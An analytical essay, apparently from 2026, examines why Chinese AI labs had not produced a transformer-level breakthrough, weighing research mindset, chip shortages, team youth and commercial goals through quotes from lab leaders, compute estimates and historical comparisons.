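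Muon is also becoming more common in pre-training, according to *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026), which cites both Jordan's and Moonshot's work. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Muon matched or beat AdamW on two mixture-of-experts models, a 72-billion-parameter model and Nvidia's 30-billion-parameter Nemotron Nano. Unlike AdamW, Muon also kept improving when the program processed more text before each update, which makes it easier to spread the work over many chips. The advantage held with a newer kind of eight-bit training.

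This is stronger evidence of influence than anything in the previous section except Google's adoption of rotary embedding. But these Microsoft, Nvidia and Mistral models were not at the frontier. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have not disclosed which algorithms they use to train their flagship models, so outsiders can't tell whether they switched to a Chinese method, already had something similar or had something better.

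Adoption also doesn't show who had the idea. Labs in both countries use Muon, which Jordan devised and Moonshot made practical for very large models, but counting its users doesn't show how much credit each deserves. GRPO is popular partly because it is simple and saves memory, and it would have those advantages even if none of its parts were new. Mistral could not have adopted OpenAI's method for o1, even if that method was older and better, because OpenAI had kept it secret.

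## Why no breakthrough had come, and whether that will last

Hassabis blamed the lack of Chinese breakthroughs mainly on mindset. Several leading Chinese researchers partly agree, but they also blame a shortage of chips, and one thinks much of the difference may just be a matter of time. Another possibility is that Chinese companies are good at what they are trying to do, and few are trying to replace the transformer. Each explanation leads to a different forecast of whether the lack of breakthroughs will last.

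| Explanation | Chinese labs most likely to make a breakthrough | Effect of a large new supply of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Mindset | Those that protect open-ended research, even if they have few chips | Small, because companies would use the chips for proven methods |
| Compute | Those with the most chips, such as ByteDance and Alibaba | Large, after a year or two of experiments |
| Time | Those with the most experienced teams | Moderate, because the teams would improve anyway |
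| Other goals | Those whose customers need something that doesn't exist yet | Mostly cheaper and more widely used products |

### What Chinese researchers say about caution

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, made much the same criticism as Hassabis eighteen months before the podcast. In a July 2024 interview, translated by the newsletter ChinaTalk in *DeepSeek*, he said that people often put China a year or two behind the United States but that "the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation". For thirty years, he said, Chinese companies had concentrated on making money and neglected innovation. He thought they suffered from "a lack of confidence and knowledge of how to organize high-density talent" rather than a shortage of capital, since ByteDance and Tencent made large profits.

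Liang tried to run DeepSeek differently. Anyone at the company could use its chips without asking permission. A young researcher who had studied how attention methods developed wanted to design an alternative, and came up with the idea for latent attention, DeepSeek's method of shrinking the key-value cache. DeepSeek then formed a team, which spent months making it work.

Three other prominent researchers discussed the same problem at a conference in Beijing on 10 January 2026, six days before the podcast came out. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* translates what they said. Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, thought China might still lack "enough people willing to break new paradigms or take very risky bets". He said Chinese teams are confident of reproducing a method within months once someone has proved that it works. But he said they are much less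 willing to explore continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its training, because nobody knows whether it can be done. Hassabis also counts the lack of continual learning among the main weaknesses of today's models.

Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, said wealthy Americans kept putting money into early electric cars despite leaking roofs and fatal accidents, whereas wealthy people in China "prefer safe things". Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, said "there is indeed a gap in research, especially in enterprise AI labs".

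This is good evidence for Hassabis's explanation, because none of these people had an obvious reason to belittle Chinese research. Zhipu, for example, had just gone public in Hong Kong.

But they didn't describe the caution as a fixed national trait. Yao attributed it to the economy and the business environment as well as to culture, and thought American labs might differ more from one another than from Chinese ones. Lin and Tang both found younger Chinese researchers more willing to take risks.

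Caution can also be a sensible response to having few resources, so the same manager might take more risks at Google than at Zhipu. If properly testing an unproven idea took $10 million worth of computing, a failed test would use up 1 per cent of a $1 billion computing budget but 20 per cent of a $50 million one. Tang said that one wrong bet could set his company back half a year.

### Why a shortage of chips hits exploratory research first

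The moderator in Beijing asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Yao thought the probability was "quite high". According to ChinaTalk, Lin said 20 per cent and called this "already very optimistic". Other reports put his estimate slightly lower, including Liu's *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*, which quotes him as saying "Below 20 percent".

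Lin's main reason was compute. He thought the United States might have 10 to 100 times as much. He said OpenAI and others put a huge amount of their compute into research on next-generation models, but at Alibaba "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute".

The lower end of his range is closer to the truth for the two countries as a whole. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, a share that had been falling. The rest of the world therefore owned less than 19 times as much, so American companies can't have owned 100 times as much. The gap between individual companies can be wider, though, because each of the top American cloud companies owned more than all Chinese companies together.

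Alibaba also planned to spend much less on AI than Microsoft. It planned to invest over $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

A lab that is short of chips tends to cut exploratory work first because its other commitments are hard to reduce. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and uses 70 to serve customers, 15 to train its next model and 15 to try new ideas. If it loses 10 units, it won't want to turn customers away, and a smaller training run would leave it with a worse model than its competitors'. It will probably take all 10 units from the experiments, cutting exploration by two-thirds even though its total compute fell by only 10 per cent.

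Fewer experiments also mean fewer chances to find a breakthrough. If one idea in a hundred leads to a breakthrough, a lab that can test 20 ideas has an 18 per cent chance of finding at least one, while a lab that can test 200 has an 87 per cent chance.

Chinese start-ups do run many experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu disclosed their research spending when they went public, and Epoch AI found that final training runs used less than half of each company's research and development compute, as was also true at OpenAI in 2024. But the rest includes work that mainly prepares the next model, such as generating training data and testing how existing methods scale. These figures also exclude the compute used to serve customers, which Lin said accounts for most of Alibaba's compute.

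Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* draws another conclusion from the same spending: a lab that copies the leaders still has to pay for its own experiments. If so, a follower has less compute left for original work than one might expect.

### What Liang says about compute

In July 2026, minutes of Liang's meeting with investors in DeepSeek's first outside funding round appeared online. According to Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, he told them that all the differences in talent, models and applications "can be attributed to differences in computing power resources". Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the minutes. But they probably have some basis in what he said, because according to Fortune (2026) he then paused a further funding round, partly out of frustration at the online reports of his comments.

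According to the minutes, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. The minutes also give a figure of about 800 billion active parameters (the ones that run for each token) for the largest AI models, compared with tens of billions for China's most advanced models. Training a model with ten times as many active parameters takes ten times as much computation on the same text, and 100 times as much if the developer also uses ten times as much text. Liang said that DeepSeek couldn't afford to train a model of that size even if it spent all the new money, about $7 billion, on computing.

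It isn't clear how far he had changed his mind. In 2024 he had already said that DeepSeek's own problem was the bans on advanced chips, and his remarks about confidence were about Chinese companies in general. In 2026 he was also talking to people who were deciding how much money to give him, so he had a reason to emphasise what money can buy.

Liang also told the investors that exploratory research needs "very few" chips and that "what it needs is ideas", according to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*. If he is right, the chip shortage explains why DeepSeek's models are weaker than the best American ones, but not why DeepSeek hasn't invented a successor to the transformer. That fits Hassabis's explanation, which is mindset, better than Liang's, which is the shortage. But Hassabis has called compute the biggest bottleneck for his own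 researchers, which fits Liang's explanation better.

There is evidence for both accounts. Google needed only eight chips to train the 2017 transformer, so a lack of hardware would not have stopped DeepSeek from making a discovery of that kind. But the reinforcement learning method DeepSeek used for reasoning models failed on small models, and a lab with only enough chips for those might have dropped the idea. The chip shortage therefore better explains why Chinese labs were not first with reasoning models than why they have not replaced the transformer.

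Comparing Chinese companies with one another also gives mixed results. ByteDance has far more money than DeepSeek, yet DeepSeek has produced more of the well-known changes to model design, which supports the mindset explanation. But DeepSeek was never poor for a Chinese start-up. In 2023 its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was the only Chinese company outside the technology giants with 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. DeepSeek had both an unusual culture and an unusual number of chips, so its record can't show which mattered more.

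ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* compares Liang with Hassabis. DeepSeek tries to limit compulsory tasks to half of its employees' time and lets them choose their own research for the rest, if compute is available. That sounds much like the exploratory research Hassabis wants. But when an investor asked whether Bell Labs was a model for DeepSeek, Liang said no, because DeepSeek, unlike Bell Labs, needs to make money. He also said that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling training data, which mainly helps the company catch up.

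### Whether scarcity leads to better designs

Arthur Mensch of Mistral doubted that a lack of chips was holding China back. At Davos he said that China "does well without Nvidia chips", according to TahawulTech's *Mistral head suggests that China is not behind the West in AI*. He was replying to Hassabis and to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who thought export controls were slowing China down and compared selling it the best chips to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

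Others have gone further and argued that scarcity helps. Lin said in Beijing that rich labs sometimes waste chips, while poor ones have to design their algorithms and hardware systems together to get the most out of both. Speakers at another Davos discussion agreed that limited compute had pushed Chinese companies to focus on efficiency from the start, according to Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*.

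The Chinese work from 2024 and 2025 partly supports this. DeepSeek and Moonshot produced several clever ways of saving memory and computation, which a lab with plenty of chips would have had less reason to look for. But the shortage of chips seems to have affected the direction of their research more than the amount. A shortage encourages a lab to do known things with less computation and discourages it from trying ideas that help only in a very large model.

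Lin also described an opportunity that Alibaba missed. In 2021 the company's chip designers asked him whether large models would still be transformers in three years, which is how long a new chip takes to develop. He wouldn't commit to an answer, and told them he didn't even know whether he would still be at Alibaba. The answer turned out to be yes, and he now regrets not pushing them harder. The two teams hadn't understood each other, and neither was confident enough to make a long-term bet. That problem is close to what Hassabis means by mindset, and it had little to do with money or American rules.

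### Access to chips in 2026

Chinese companies found several ways to get more compute during 2026. In January the White House signalled that it might allow Nvidia to sell China its H200 chip, which was not Nvidia's best but was better than anything China could then buy legally. According to a Chinese press report summarised in ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), by June large Chinese technology companies were increasingly buying directly from Nvidia, instead of through intermediaries, the B300, a newer chip that the controls cover. Liang told his investors that DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", ChinaTalk reports.

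Chinese chips also improved. In June, the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0, a model it had trained without any Nvidia hardware, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). By the end of that month, the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. According to the minutes of Liang's meeting, Huawei's newest system is comparable to Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 in performance and price.

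The difficulty is making enough Chinese chips. Huawei allocated 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek, fewer than it sold to the larger internet companies. Yao thought much depended on whether China could build its own advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. LongCat shows that a company can train a competitive model on Chinese chips, but the big American companies have hundreds of thousands of chips.

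New American limits on using computing power abroad tightened the supply again in November and may delay the next flagship models from Zhipu and Moonshot. If limited compute is the main explanation for the lack of a breakthrough, these two companies should produce fewer exploratory results in 2027, whatever their researchers' attitude to risk.

### How young the Chinese teams are

Yao thought the difference in research culture might be smaller than it looked and that "much of it may simply be a matter of time". He said OpenAI began working on these problems in 2022 and Chinese efforts began in 2023. He also said researchers need years to build a shared sense of what is worth trying, which rankings don't capture. DeepSeek was not yet three years old when Hassabis gave his interview, whereas DeepMind was ten when it presented AlphaFold 2.

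Liang said DeepSeek was behind in high-quality training data because American labs had started earlier, while Chinese labs had been working on it seriously for only about half a year. He thought more money would hardly speed up the work, but expected Chinese labs to handle the problem fairly well within a year.

Universities had also started late. According to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, Tang said that when he returned to Tsinghua a couple of years earlier, many professors had no AI chips while companies had tens of thousands. By the beginning of 2026, he put the gap between companies and universities at about tenfold, and he saw professors turning to model design and continual learning. This shift could matter a good deal because academics can work for years on ideas that a start-up would have to abandon.

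But not all of the Chinese teams are young. Tang's group dropped two successful lines of research in 2019 to work on large models, and Lin was working on them at Alibaba by 2021. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic only in 2021, and it reached the frontier within about three years. Its founders brought their experience and raised far more money than Zhipu could. A company can apparently make up for a late start if it can hire people who have already done the work and buy enough chips.

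### Chinese companies with other goals

Chinese labs may also have produced few breakthroughs of the kind Hassabis wants because most of them have other goals. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* and Chan's congressional testimony both make this argument. The Chinese government and most of the industry are trying to make models efficient, get people and companies to use them, and build them into physical products such as robots. Government policy and the shortage of chips both encourage this.

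Publishing model weights serves these goals well. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes a cycle in which low prices and open weights bring in users, whose experience improves the models, which then attract more users. By March 2026, other developers had made more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. A company can succeed this way without inventing a new kind of model.

The neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo agrees with Hassabis about what DeepSeek did but thinks it matters more. In an interview translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, he accepts that DeepSeek's R1 was not an original breakthrough "from 0 to 1" like the transformer. He calls it development "from 1 to 100" at unprecedented speed and thinks that this can have the greater impact.

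The argument that Chinese labs have made no breakthrough because they weren't looking for one fits China's industry as a whole better than its most ambitious labs. Liang has said since 2024 that DeepSeek's goal is artificial general intelligence, and he told his investors that continual learning was the most important problem. Tang planned to work on new model designs in 2026.

Commercial conditions may still hold Chinese labs back. Yao said business customers in the United States are more willing to pay for AI, so many Chinese teams have to look for customers abroad. An American lab can earn more from the same model and spend the difference on research.

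Gul argues that China's strength is its large number of capable companies. The American frontier is largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while dozens of Chinese companies build competitive models. He thinks no single Chinese company may ever beat the American leaders at everything, but different ones could overtake them in different areas, as ByteDance has in video. Having many labs also protects China if one or two of them fail.

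Liang sees the same crowd as a waste. He told his investors that China had far too many companies building foundation models, that "every player does the same thing", and that this spread resources thin. Whether the numbers help depends on how different their research is. Suppose that each of ten labs has a 5 per cent chance of making a breakthrough in a given year. If they pursue unrelated ideas, the chance that at least one succeeds is

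$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 0.40$$

But if all ten bet on the same idea, the chance is still only 5 per cent. Yao describes Chinese labs as rushing to improve whatever someone else has proved, which is closer to this second case. Gul's argument is stronger for products, where ten companies can serve ten different kinds of customer with much the same technology.

### Testing the mindset explanation on Google

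Google has protected long-term research for many years and has far more chips than any Chinese lab, advantages that Hassabis says those labs lack. It still had a difficult 2026. Its flagship model was late, and other senior people left besides Jumper and Shazeer. Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, left after 27 years at Google to found a start-up with three other senior researchers, according to Axios. Several employees resigned over a contract with the Pentagon. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote in his memo on the changes that "we have to accelerate all this work".

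Hassabis was talking about invention, so these difficulties in getting products out on time don't refute him. But they do show that an exploratory mindset and plenty of chips aren't enough to stay in front. The mindset may even delay releases, since researchers working on distant problems aren't finishing the next product. Researchers can also take it with them when they leave, so it is a less lasting advantage for Google than a data centre.

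Hassabis's career also shows how much he values resources. ChinaTalk, citing Sebastian Mallaby's biography *The Infinity Machine*, recounts how Google's co-founder Larry Page persuaded him to sell DeepMind. Page asked whether he wanted to spend the best years of his career gathering resources like Google's or use Google's straight away. Hassabis sold, giving up some of his independence. He would have had much less reason to do so if mindset had been the main requirement for a breakthrough.

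OpenAI also fits the explanation poorly. It was under heavy pressure to sell products when it became the first to release a reasoning model, so a lab evidently doesn't have to be sheltered from the market to invent something important. Yao thought that commercial work had weakened OpenAI's experimental culture, but he still named it when the moderator asked who was most likely to lead the next big change in methods.

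### Followers that became leaders

Yao based his optimism on manufacturing and electric cars, where Chinese companies first reproduced foreign products and then often made better ones. BYD sold more battery-powered cars than Tesla in 2025. Many of its cars use lithium iron phosphate batteries, which came out of research at the University of Texas in the 1990s. Chinese companies made these batteries cheap and reliable enough for ordinary cars and now produce nearly all of them. They took over the industry without making its founding discovery, so this case counts more against the idea that the West will keep its edge than against Hassabis's claim about invention.

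Japanese memory chip makers began as followers but also became inventors. Intel introduced the first commercially successful dynamic memory chip in 1970. Japanese companies learned to make such chips with fewer defects, and by the mid-1980s they had most of the world market. Intel stopped making them in 1985. A year earlier, Fujio Masuoka of Toshiba had presented flash memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off and now stores the data in nearly every phone. Japanese industry went from copying one kind of memory chip to inventing another in about fifteen years, although Intel was quicker than Toshiba to build a business on flash.

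Both examples are successes, which are easy to find if one looks only for them. In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to base its main computers on IBM's System/360. Its engineers reproduced the design, but their machines stayed years behind the American ones, partly because IBM kept releasing new models for them to copy.

The comparison with language models also fails in some respects. Makers of memory chips and batteries knew they needed more capacity at a lower cost with fewer faults, and a careful manufacturer could get there by steady improvement. Nobody knows what a successor to the transformer would look like. Japanese chipmakers could also buy the best American equipment, and Chinese battery makers controlled much of their own supply chain, whereas Chinese AI labs depend on chips that a foreign government restricts. But a newcomer to AI can read most of the basic research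 for free, which makes catching up easier than it was in either of those industries.

### How much a record of following predicts

The record up to January 2026 was too short to predict much. By the earlier estimate, Chinese labs good enough to make a third of all inventions like the transformer still had a 90 per cent chance of making none in three years. If Chinese labs were incapable of such inventions, the chance would be 100 per cent. Someone who started out thinking the two possibilities equally likely should therefore have ended up only slightly more pessimistic:

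$$\frac{1}{1+0.9}\approx 53\%$$

The absence of a Chinese breakthrough is more informative if the standard is an advance like o1 rather than one like the transformer, because smaller advances are more frequent. If advances as big as reasoning models come about once a year, equally good Chinese labs would have only about a 37 per cent chance of producing none in three years. For advances as big as the transformer, the same calculation gives 73 per cent. Both figures rest on guesses about how often such advances occur.

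Even then, we can't tell from the record why Chinese labs were following, and whether they will keep following depends on the reason. Inexperience goes away by itself, and caution may fade too if Lin and Tang are right about younger researchers. DeepSeek's success has also given other companies an example to follow. The chip shortage looks likely to last longest, because China's share of the world's AI computing power was falling and Huawei couldn't make enough chips to replace Nvidia's. Hassabis considers mindset the main obstacle, but a lasting Western lead would probably depend more on chips.

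That edge could survive even a Chinese breakthrough. *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that labs with a lot of compute can copy labs with little, especially if those labs publish their models. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek would not change to closed source. If it published a better design than the transformer, Google could train a much larger version within months.
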